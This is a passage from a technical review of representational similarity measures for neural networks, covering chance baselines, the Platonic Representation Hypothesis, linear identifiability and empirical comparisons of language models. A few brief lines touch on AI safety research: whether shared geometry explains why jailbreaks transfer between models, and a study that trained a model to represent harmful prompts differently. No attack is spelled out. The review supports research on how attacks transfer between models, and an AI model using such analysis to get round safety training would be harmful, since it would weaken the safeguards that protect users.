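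Overlap also depends on the number of inputs, n. Adding inputs while k stays fixed brings each input's nearest neighbours closer, so the comparison becomes finer and the overlap usually falls. Shi and colleagues found that overlap stayed nearly stable in several image and text models when k grew in proportion to n. It is therefore fairer to compare Angell and colleagues' figures with an overlap measured at k = 10 on 1,000 inputs than on 10,000.

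### Which changes each measure ignores

| Change to one model's vectors | RSA (Euclidean) | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Adding one vector to all of them | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Uniform scaling | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Stretching some dimensions | Can change | Can change | Can change |
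| Changing distances but keeping their order | Unchanged only with rank correlation | Can change | Unchanged |

All three measures can change when an invertible linear map is applied to one model's embeddings, so two models can score low even if such a map relates them. Neighbour overlap allows the most change in distances. It stays the same even if distances change differently for each input, as long as the order of the other inputs from nearest to farthest does not change.

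### Few inputs and many dimensions

Plain CKA can be close to 1 for two sets of random numbers. Suppose each model gives every input a vector of d independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's dot product with itself, on the diagonal of the table, is then about d, while its dot products with other inputs are only about √d in size. With many dimensions, both tables are large on the diagonal and small elsewhere, so they look alike whatever the inputs are. The diagonal products add up to about n·d². Off the diagonal, the products of the two tables roughly cancel, but the squares in each table still add up to about n²·d. The score is therefore about

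n·d² / (n·d² + n²·d) = d / (d + n)

This agrees closely with an approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote from earlier work. For 4,096 dimensions it gives the following baselines.

| Inputs | Plain CKA of unrelated random vectors | Chance neighbour overlap, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.1% |

Hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so their baseline is usually lower than the table suggests, but it can still be large. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) uses the plain formula on groups of 201 and 224 reasoning problems and reports average scores of 0.90 and 0.83 between language models. Random vectors with 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.95 on groups of either size, so the absolute level of such scores is hard to interpret without a shuffled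 control.

The debiased version of CKA removes the diagonal and centres what remains. It sets the diagonal of each table to zero, leaves it there, and replaces every other cell with

Ã_ij = A_ij − r_i/(n − 2) − r_j/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where r_i is the sum of row i and T is the sum of the whole table. The rest of the calculation is the same, and the score can now range from −1 to 1. For unrelated data it is close to 0. In the four-sentence example it is 0.95, so bias does not explain the disagreement between CKA and neighbour overlap there.

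Murphy and colleagues tested plain and debiased CKA on image networks and brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. With 720 pictures, plain CKA was only slightly higher for correctly matched scans than for scans assigned to the wrong pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for the mismatched scans and small but positive for correctly matched scans of early visual areas. Debiasing matters even more when researchers save memory by averaging over small batches of inputs, as *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) does, because each batch has few inputs relative to dimensions.

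Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any of these measures. They shuffle one model's inputs many times, recalculate the score each time, and take a high quantile c of the results. A score s below c becomes 0, and a higher one becomes (s − c)/(s_max − c), where s_max is the measure's maximum, so perfect agreement scores 1.

### Outliers and dominant components

The best-known critique of CKA is *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022), which compares a set of vectors with a copy in which some of them have moved together in one direction. As the distance grows, CKA approaches a limit proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller group, whether moved or unmoved. For one outlier among 10,000 inputs, that factor is about 0.0001. Even if the vectors varied equally along 4,096 dimensions, moving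 one vector of average length far enough would reduce CKA from 1 to about 0.006, although the other 9,999 had not moved.

Moving a group of inputs together can have the same effect over much shorter distances. Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes and slid one cube away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, although the arrangement within each cube did not change. They also moved some of an image network's last-layer vectors in a direction that did not affect how well a linear classifier could separate the classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, but a single classifier could still sort both the original and the altered set with over 90% accuracy.

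They then retrained an image network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its own layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the similarity of all the layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered it. They also made the chart of layer similarities resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin. One network trained for high similarity had moved a set of images, all from one class, far from the rest.

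Davari and colleagues made these manipulations deliberately, and they accept that some may not arise in many applications. Their experiments show that CKA can be badly misleading about behaviour, but not how often it is. They also cite natural cases. Nguyen and others traced high CKA between the later layers of large image networks to a few dominant inputs. Ding and others deleted low-variance components and saw little change in CKA, even when a classifier trained on the vectors became much less accurate.

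A few inputs can also raise the score. Suppose one model separates the four sentences only by topic and another only by form, with two units between the groups. Their CKA is 0. Adding two long documents that both models place five units away along a further axis raises CKA to 0.99, although the models still arrange the four sentences in unrelated ways. Debiasing lowers the score only to 0.98. With k = 1, neighbour overlap rises to just one third, because only the two documents have the same nearest neighbour in both models, namely each other.

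### Prompts and layers

The agreement in that example is real but concerns only length. Topic can similarly account for neighbour overlap. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts on 100 topics, 100 on each, and two models agree on the topics and nothing else. They share about 10% of neighbours at k = 10, a hundred times the chance level, and all of them at k = 99. Using several templates can have the same effect, since both models may simply group the prompts by template. If every prompt has the same template, centring removes any constant offset the template adds.

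Shuffling all the prompts does not correct for this, because it also breaks the match in length and topic, so agreement due to length and topic still counts as genuine. Shuffling only among prompts of similar length, topic and template gives a stricter baseline. Gröger and colleagues also mention a regression method, by Cui and others, for removing the effect of shared input statistics from RSA and CKA.

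A similarity score also depends on the prompts used to measure it. Angell and colleagues use harmless instructions so that refusal mechanisms do not influence the score. But two models can represent harmless prompts similarly and harmful ones differently. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second model. In one pair, CKA fell by 0.63 on harmful prompts but changed by only 0.01 on harmless ones.

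Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, and the highest of 1,024 noisy scores will exceed the average even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues show that this excess grows at most in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of pairs. For two 80-layer models, with 6,400 pairs, that bound is about 12% higher than for two 32-layer models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M.

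Their remedy is to repeat the whole search after each shuffle and compare the best real score with the best shuffled ones. Shi and colleagues object that calibrating a maximum can also remove a genuine trend, because the maximum expected by chance depends on how many dimensions a model effectively uses. Choosing the layer in advance avoids the search, as long as the choice does not depend on the result. Angell and colleagues chose their layer because its depth best predicted the transfer of jailbreaks. This may make the relation between similarity and transfer look stronger than it would in new data, though it does not inflate the similarity scores themselves.

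### Shared structure and what models do with it

A high score that passes all these checks still does not show that both models use the shared structure to produce their outputs. Each measure compares the vectors at one layer without considering the weights that are applied to them next. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to a direction, variation along that direction does not affect that layer's output, but it still counts in the score. Two models could therefore score high mainly because they share features that one or both of them do not use.

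Usama and Chang looked for such a case in language models. They trained a linear classifier on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied the classifier to a second model. It was right 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the evidence that the models encode this information similarly is thin. When they removed the directions the classifier relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed, depending on the test. The models may hold the same information in directions that the experiment left intact. A stronger test would first establish a clear shared feature, then alter it in both models and check whether their outputs change in the same way.

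## Theoretical reasons for and against convergence

Several theories offer reasons why separately trained models should agree, which is something even a well-controlled similarity score does not explain. Some theories start from the world that produced the data, others from the models' outputs or the structure of language, and they predict different degrees of agreement.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

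Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks are coming to represent data in similar ways, even when they are trained for different purposes or on different media, such as images and text, and that they are converging on a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Networks could also converge on something narrower, such as patterns common in internet text, so evidence of convergence does not by itself show what they are converging on.

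Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence. First, a model trained on more tasks has fewer representations that can support them all, and predicting the next token amounts to many tasks at once. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to come close to it. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, partly because developers penalize complicated ones, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with model size. Without it, a large model could fit the same data in some needlessly unusual way.

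The first two pressures cannot narrow the options to one set of vectors. The stretched toy model gives the same outputs as the original, so the two perform equally well, and adding tasks rules out neither. A preference for simplicity might favor one of them. In the recommender systems that Steck and colleagues studied, one kind of penalty on large numbers determined the vectors up to a rotation. It is not known whether anything similar happens in a deep language model.

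### Similarity from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical result for an idealized world made up of separate events. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two events occur close together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

If two events each account for 10% of observations, they would make up 1% of nearby pairs by chance. If they make up 4% instead, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.4.

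The result concerns contrastive learners, which are models that learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Such a learner gives each observation a vector and scores a pair by the dot product of its two vectors. The best possible score is the log of the odds that the pair is genuine, which equals the PMI plus a constant:

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

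Suppose one learner sees a photograph of each event and another reads a caption. If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either, any two captions occur together as often as the corresponding photographs. The PMI values are the same, so both learners arrive at the same dot products, apart from the constant.

If the inner products in two models differ only by a constant c, the distances between their vectors are the same. The squared distance between two vectors is f(a) · f(a) + f(b) · f(b) − 2 f(a) · f(b), so the constant enters as c + c − 2c and cancels. Two sets of vectors with the same distances can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift.

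The derivation assumes that:

- the world consists of discrete events, and each observation corresponds to exactly one of them;
- both learners are contrastive, score pairs by dot products and count the same gap in time as "close together";
- both have enough data and reach the best solution;
- vectors exist whose dot products reproduce the PMI values exactly.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information. For example, a photograph cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption omits most of what a photograph shows. They suggest that the amount of information two models' inputs share limits how closely the models can agree. They also mention a cause of convergence unrelated to reality, which is that developers favour similar designs suited to the same hardware and often aim for human-like behaviour.

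The one-to-one assumption matters less for two language models, because both read text. If they train on text with the same statistics, the same argument applies without any photographs or underlying events. They then share a description of how pieces of text occur together. But the result does not directly cover chat models, because they learn by predicting the next token, not by judging pairs.

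Critics object that the hypothesis does not make clear what representations converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. The PMI result supplies a definite endpoint, but Huh and colleagues call it only one candidate. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on the endpoint. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", which does not specify which of the four standards the models should meet.

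### Identical outputs

Another argument starts from the models' outputs and needs no assumptions about the world. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under certain conditions, if two models have identical output probabilities, their last hidden states are related by an invertible linear map.

A language model's final step gives token y after text x the probability

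p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

where f(x) is the last hidden state, g(y) is an output vector that the model has learned for the token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose a second model, with hidden states f′ and output vectors g′, gives the same probabilities for every text. Dividing the probability of token a by that of token b cancels the sum, and taking logs gives

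(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x)

Each pair of tokens supplies one such equation. If the hidden states have d dimensions, choose d pairs whose differences point in independent directions in both models, and stack the differences as the rows of two square tables, D and D′. Then D f(x) = D′ f′(x), and since D′ has an inverse,

f′(x) = D′⁻¹ D f(x)

The table D′⁻¹D is the same for every text, so one linear map relates all the hidden states.

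In the toy models, let the rows of D be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of D′ be (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The kitten sentence is at (4, 1) in the first model and (4, 10) in the stretched one, so its log-odds are 4 and 1 in both. Under the theorem, the two spaces can differ by a linear map such as this stretch, but not by a nonlinear one.

The proof needs at least d + 1 tokens with sufficiently varied output vectors, where d is the number of dimensions. This is usually easy to satisfy, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The other conditions are harder to meet, because the two models need the same vocabulary, the same number of dimensions and exactly equal probabilities. The conclusion covers only the last hidden state. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier ones. This fits the theorem,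 although models of different widths fall outside its conditions.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirements of equal dimensions and varied output vectors. It separates the part of each hidden state that affects the output probabilities from the part that does not. It proves that if two models have identical outputs, an invertible linear map relates the parts that affect those outputs, while the other parts can differ in any way. A similarity score for the whole hidden state may therefore mix a part that the theorem constrains with one that it does not.

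They also show that some features appear either in all models with the same outputs or in none. For instance, if a linear classifier can predict from one model's hidden states how that model would answer "Is the text written in English?", then under suitable conditions a linear classifier can do the same for every model with the same outputs.

Two models would meet the main condition if both learned the distribution of the same data perfectly. Marconato and colleagues explain that this may not happen, because the number of dimensions limits which distributions a model can express, and because the formula gives every text a nonzero probability, even texts that never occur. They suspect, but have not proved, that the result extends to models with different tokenizers, on the tokens the models share.

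Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem only relates two learned representations to each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes this from showing that either representation recovers the variables that generated the data. Linear identifiability could therefore produce convergence without supporting the Platonic claim about reality.

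### Nearly identical outputs

Real models never have exactly equal outputs, so the theorem is useful in practice only if models with similar outputs also have hidden states that are approximately related by a linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that this can fail even when the outputs are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

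KL divergence weights differences between models by token probability, so it can be small even when the log-odds between rare tokens differ greatly. Suppose two models both give the right token a probability of 0.999. One gives two other tokens 0.0009 and 0.0001, and the other gives them the reverse. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, but the log-odds between the two tokens are 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other. The proof of linear identifiability depends on log-odds.

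The paper constructs such pairs by reassigning output vectors among the tokens and moving the hidden states to match. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident in the same token without changing the hidden states. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which would be 1 if a linear map related the hidden states, never exceeded 0.001.

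This proves that such pairs exist, but not that training often produces them. The paper's real example is weaker: two image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other placed them between cars and horses, and their canonical correlation was 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they did the task equally well, but their outputs were not nearly identical.

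Models with close output distributions must have similar representations if closeness is measured by a stricter distance, which compares log-probabilities and so also counts differences on unlikely tokens. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have d dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most 2dε, on a scale where 1 means unrelated. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. Even with two dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.25, and the two image classifiers were about 1.55 apart. In a simple synthetic task, wider networks tended to learn closer distributions and more similar representations, so large models' representations may be more similar than the bound guarantees.

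*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines identifiability with a tolerance for error. It proves that when only a rigid transformation such as a rotation remains unknown, independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent axes, can determine the coordinates up to their order and signs. The paper also reports near-identifiability in existing pretrained models, which suggests that the worst cases are not typical.

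### Shared structure across languages

These theorems concern the last hidden state, but researchers often find the most agreement in middle layers. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern by assuming that sentences have a hidden hierarchy. Its artificial languages are generated from grammars in which the symbol at the top of a tree expands into other symbols, level by level, until the bottom level gives the tokens. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but differ in the rules and symbols below. A sentence and its translation have the same upper tree, which represents their meaning.

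For such languages, an exact procedure, belief propagation, gives the best possible prediction of the next token. It works up the tree from the observed tokens to estimate the hidden symbols, then back down to predict the next token. Doshi and colleagues build a theoretical network in which each layer carries out one step of the procedure. The early and late layers handle symbols specific to one language, while the middle layers contain the shared ones, so translations look most alike there. They never match perfectly, because the network must keep language-specific details for the final prediction.

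Eight-layer transformers trained on these artificial languages showed the same pattern. Their representations of translations were more alike when the languages shared more levels and when the models had more training data. The pattern also appeared between two models trained separately, each on one language. Doshi and colleagues measured agreement on neighbours, partly because Gröger and colleagues had found only limited support for the Platonic hypothesis with global measures such as CKA.

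A single model can arrange two languages alike, with similar neighbours in each, without using the same directions for both. Doshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify a shared symbol from one language's hidden states, then applied it to the other language in the same model. The classifier failed when the model's training data kept the two languages apart, however much data there was. It worked once the data included enough sentences that mixed the languages, and halving the rate of mixing roughly doubled the amount of data required.

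The theory also predicts that subtracting the part of each layer's representation that is linearly predictable from the previous layer will make the representations of translations more alike, because it removes language-specific details carried forward from earlier layers. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this across most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences paired with Romanian and Polish ones. This is the best evidence that the theory applies beyond artificial languages.

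Much of the agreement, however, follows from the assumption that the languages share a hierarchy. The main analysis assumes every sentence has a tree of the same shape, though a further test with varying trees gave the same general architecture. The theory treats images and text as two "languages" only by analogy, and it does not yet cover methods such as joint embedding, which train representations directly. It implies that two English models would carry out the same procedure unless one had learned fewer levels, so it does not explain other differences between them. It covers next-token training, so it makes no prediction about refusals that come from later safety training.

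### Matching structure and meaning

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that models may organize inputs in similar ways but deny that this shows what their vectors represent. They draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state inside a system occurs when a dog is present, and also when a horse appears in poor light. The state might represent "dog", which would make its response to the horse an error, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse", which would make both responses correct. The correlation between the state and these animals does not determine which it represents.

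The same difficulty arises with two models. If both group badly lit horses with dogs, their similarity tables can match perfectly, but it is still unclear what the cluster is about. Many philosophers use a state's function to determine what it is about. Some tie function to evolution, which would exclude language models, but Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's view that learning can also give a state its function. On that view, to establish what a vector is about, researchers would have to show how later parts of a model use it and how this helps the model succeed.

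Landau and Keren's objection applies to the claim that models recover reality itself. It doesn't rule out a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Explaining why attacks transfer doesn't require the stronger claim, because an attack depends on how a model processes an input, regardless of what its vectors represent. But their demand for evidence that models use these vectors still matters, since similar vectors could help explain transfer only if both models use them in similar ways.

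### What each argument would deliver

| Argument | Shared geometry, if the assumptions hold | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, capacity and simplicity | No particular standard | Capable, general models |
| Learning from co-occurrence | Same up to rotation, plus a shift | Contrastive learners |
| Identical outputs | Same up to an invertible linear map | The part of the last hidden state that affects outputs |
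| Small KL divergence | None guaranteed | The last hidden state |
| Shared hierarchy across languages | Partly the same neighbours | Mainly middle layers |

None of these arguments implies that separately trained models share the same coordinates, though independent component analysis might sometimes recover nearly matching ones. Landau and Keren's objection concerns what the geometry means, not how closely it matches across models, so it does not change the table.

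Linear identifiability is the most firmly proven of these arguments. But Huh and colleagues measure convergence by whether models share neighbours, and embeddings that match up to a linear map need not have the same neighbours. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain the convergence they measure.

Linear identifiability also offers little support for the idea that shared geometry causes attacks to transfer, because it assumes that two models produce identical outputs. Any text jailbreak that works on one such model must also work on the other, so the identical behaviour would explain both the similar hidden states and the shared weaknesses.

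## Comparisons of independently trained models

No real pair of language models meets the conditions of these theorems exactly, so researchers have to measure how much the models agree. Some have compared language models with image models, and others have compared language models with one another, using reasoning problems, single words or token embeddings. The results depend heavily on how each study handles chance agreement and on the surface features its inputs share.

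### Language models and image models

Huh and colleagues published the best-known measurements in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" in 2024. They gave pictures to image models and the matching captions to language models, then scored how similarly the two kinds of model arranged them in embedding space. Language models that were better at predicting text resembled the image models more, both on global measures such as CKA and on neighbour overlap.

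Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,024 captioned images, 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and 17 image models from five families, which gives 204 pairs. For each caption, they averaged a language model's hidden states over all tokens. Like Huh and colleagues, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

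Plain CKA and the search for the best pair of layers both inflate the scores of large models, and the widest models here had eight times as many dimensions as there were images. The inflation also affects models whose representations are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues describe a case in which the measured score approaches 1 as the vectors get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, even if the true CKA is, say, 0.25.

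Their correction compares each score with a threshold that about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. Suppose a pair of wide models scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, and a pair of narrow models scores 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25. The wide pair looks more similar, but its corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, the same as the narrow pair's (0.4 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2.

The table shows the correlation between the language models' ability and their similarity to the image models, before and after the correction. The rotation figures come from a subset of 48 pairs.

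| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | Correlation with ability, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit of a rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction weakened the global trend, but all 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would predict, on both global and local measures. A correlation of 0.45 remains, although the debiased version of CKA shows no trend. The objection by Shi and colleagues to calibrating a maximum applies here too. The trend in neighbour overlap does not depend on that dispute, because the correction barely changed it.

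Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other. Another experiment, with 1,024 videos, gave a similar result, though neighbour overlap rose clearly with the language models' ability only when the video model was large enough.

They also argue that the models do not agree on how near the neighbours are. RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel gave raw scores near 1, but after the correction most pairs showed no agreement beyond chance. This is weak evidence, because a kernel that narrow makes almost every off-diagonal cell in both tables close to zero, so the test may have had too little left to compare. With wider kernels, the models did agree more than chance would predict, but the agreement no longer grew with ability.

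Landau and Keren take the re-test as support for their own objection about what vectors represent, but the two problems are different. The inflation that Gröger and colleagues found comes from using too few inputs and would shrink with more, whereas Fodor's problem of the dog and the badly lit horse would remain with any number.

### Trained and untrained language models

Usama and Chang compare language models with one another, which the re-test does not do. They use 14 chat models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion, as a check. The inputs are 800 problems, 200 each from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They represent each problem by the hidden state of its last token and compare models using plain linear CKA and neighbour overlap at k = 5.

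In their most surprising result, untrained networks with random weights agreed with one another more than the trained models did.

| Measure | Untrained pairs | Trained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that transformers start out similar because they share a design, and that training then makes them less similar, whereas the Platonic hypothesis implies that training makes them more similar.

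The CKA figures alone cannot support that conclusion. With 800 inputs, unrelated random vectors would score about 0.84 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.72 in 2,048, so 0.864 may be little more than chance. Training could also lower the chance level. If it concentrated the variation in about 200 directions, unrelated vectors would score only 0.2, and the trained models' 0.612 would be further above chance than 0.864 is. Usama and Chang do not report debiased scores, which would settle this.

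Neighbour overlap, by contrast, has a chance level of 0.6%, and two models that agreed only on which of the four tests each problem came from would share about 2.5% of neighbours. The untrained networks share 59%, so they do arrange the problems alike. This similarity needs an explanation, because the networks have not learned anything.

The trained models had a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, which Usama and Chang attribute to the models' different tokenizers. But plain CKA is above zero even for unrelated vectors, so different tokenizers would not normally give that result. More likely, every prompt ended with the same token, such as the closing marker of a chat template. The 800 vectors at that position would then be identical before the first layer, and centring would set them all to zero.

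If so, the last hidden states of two prompts can differ only because of attention to earlier tokens. In an untrained network, attention is usually close to an even average over those tokens. Prompts with many words in common would get similar vectors, and length would matter too. Two untrained networks could have similar nearest neighbours for the same prompts because both average over the same words, even though each gives those words random vectors.

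Random networks can preserve such patterns well. If the inputs vary equally along 100 directions, two unrelated random linear maps into 4,096 dimensions have a true CKA of about 4,096/(4,096 + 100), or 0.98. Gröger and colleagues also ran unrelated random networks on shared inputs and found that plain CKA rose with width while the corrected score stayed at zero. The corrected score cannot stay at zero for every kind of input, because random maps preserve the patterns well when the inputs vary in few directions.

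On this reading, the overlap between untrained networks may come from the wording and length of the prompts, whereas the overlap between trained models may come partly from meaning. Training could create overlap in meaning but reduce overlap in wording by more, so the total would still fall from 0.592 to 0.435. The fall therefore does not show that training makes models less alike in what they learn. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing prompts matched for length and vocabulary, or by removing the part of each similarity table that shared words predict.

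### Similarity and reasoning

Usama and Chang argue more broadly that language models share representations without sharing reasoning. They sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. The CKA scores mentioned earlier come from this comparison. They averaged 0.897 on the 201 hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones, which at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems (0.645, against 0.584 on the easy ones), and the two largest models showed a similar difference in CKA. If models converged by representing reality correctly, one might expect their representations to be most similar on the problems they solve.

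The slight difference in group size cannot explain the gap of 0.067, because it would change plain CKA by at most 0.03 for unrelated vectors. The mix of problems may matter more, since the hard and easy groups draw on the four tests in different proportions. Within single tests, the hard problems scored 0.110 higher in science, 0.084 higher for misconceptions and 0.007 higher for everyday situations, but 0.122 lower in mathematics. Plain CKA has a higher chance level in these smaller groups, so unequal group sizes could produce a gap in either direction.

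Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because few methods give the right answer, so successful models have to work in similar ways. They present this as a post hoc explanation that needs independent testing. For the other tests, they propose that hard problems make models spread their attention more evenly, which makes the hidden states more alike. In six models, attention was spread more evenly on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. Prompt length could account for some of this, because attention can spread further over longer prompts.

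They also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models first represent the input similarly, then represent the output differently. But if a model did better on some tests than others, the classifier could beat chance by recognizing which test a problem came from, so the dividing point may not mark a decision. The 0.274 average is also hard to reconcile with a score of 0.917 that they report elsewhere for deep layers.

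There is little evidence that models use what they share, as the experiment on removing shared directions showed. Usama and Chang also removed single attention heads, the units within a layer that each perform attention separately. Removing one head changed up to 63% of the answers in one model, though they tested only 30 problems per model and caution that such a head may be important for many reasons. The study recorded hidden states and whether the answers were correct, but did not compare the steps the models took to reach those answers. It gives good reason not to infer shared reasoning from a high CKA, but it does not show that the models reason differently.

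### Words in a fixed sentence

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses inputs that avoid much of the problem with wording. It compares 23 base models, which have no chat training, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and Pythia families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

In one test, they put about 300 words, one at a time, at the end of the same short phrase, such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of", and recorded the hidden state at that word. They repeated this with phrases about perception, typical situations, feelings and general knowledge. Only the word changes within each comparison, so two models cannot agree because some prompts are longer or share more vocabulary. In another test, they took 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words and compared how two models arranged the different uses of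 each word.

Hu and colleagues used debiased CKA, which matters because each comparison involved only about 100 inputs. At matching relative depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 in both tests, though scores dropped modestly near the last layers. Models from different families also agreed, for example Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These results are much better evidence of learned agreement than the scores on reasoning problems, although Hu and colleagues did not compare untrained networks.

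The study did include two other controls. One shuffled words among the six sentences, so that the compared words no longer shared a context. The other compared the language models with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a fixed vector based on which words occur near it. Language models agreed more with one another on the real sentences than in either control, and the gap in agreement between real and shuffled sentences grew in deeper layers.

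Hu and colleagues infer that the models share more than simple word co-occurrence. That seems right, but the comparison with Word2Vec and GloVe does not rule out shared training data as an explanation, because language models can learn much more from text than which words appear together. Part of the agreement could also come from surface features such as token count, since common words are often a single token and rare words several.

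### How context moves words

Hu and colleagues mainly studied how a word's hidden state changes with its context. For each of about 1,000 words, they subtracted its vector in a neutral sentence from its vector in each of the other sentences. The resulting displacement shows how far and in what direction the new context moves the word's vector.

Context did not move all words in the same way. In four models from different families, the direction that explained the most variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of it. Words with many others close to them in meaning tended to move less (correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3). Words for concrete things varied less in direction than words for abstract ones (correlations of −0.2 to −0.4).

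Hu and colleagues tested whether models share this pattern by using one model to predict displacements in another, without fitting a map between the two. For each test word, they calculated how similar its displacement in the source model was to those of the training words. They then used these similarities to weight the training words' displacements in the target model.

If the displacement of "dog" in the source model has a cosine of 0.9 with that of "cat" and 0.1 with that of "justice", the predicted displacement of "dog" in the target model is 0.9 times the target's displacement of "cat" plus 0.1 times its displacement of "justice". Only the weights 0.9 and 0.1 come from the source model, so the two models can have different axes and different numbers of dimensions.

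With Qwen2.5-7B as the source and a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model as targets, the predictions beat both shuffled weights and random vectors. They partly matched which words moved furthest and, after Hu and colleagues subtracted the average displacement, the direction in which each word moved. The models therefore partly share how context changes a representation, as well as how words are arranged in a given context. However, beating chance is a modest standard, and the three targets all had 8 or 9 billion parameters.

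### Token embeddings

Token embeddings are simpler to compare because they don't depend on context. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* compares models within three families (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2), and in its list of findings it claims global similarity only for models of the same family. The models in each family share a tokenizer, so every token in one model has a counterpart in the others.

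The researchers used a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA). They picked 20,000 tokens at random, calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair in each model, and correlated these similarities between models. Most pairs of models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families had high correlations, despite having different numbers of dimensions. Llama 3 base models and their chat versions had correlations near 1, so chat training hardly changes how token embeddings are arranged. The Gemma 2 models had low correlations, and the researchers don't explain why.

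The exceptions in Llama 3 are the larger models, which learn separate input and output vectors for each token, whereas some models use the same vector for both. Their output vectors agreed closely with those of other Llama 3 models, but their input vectors did not.

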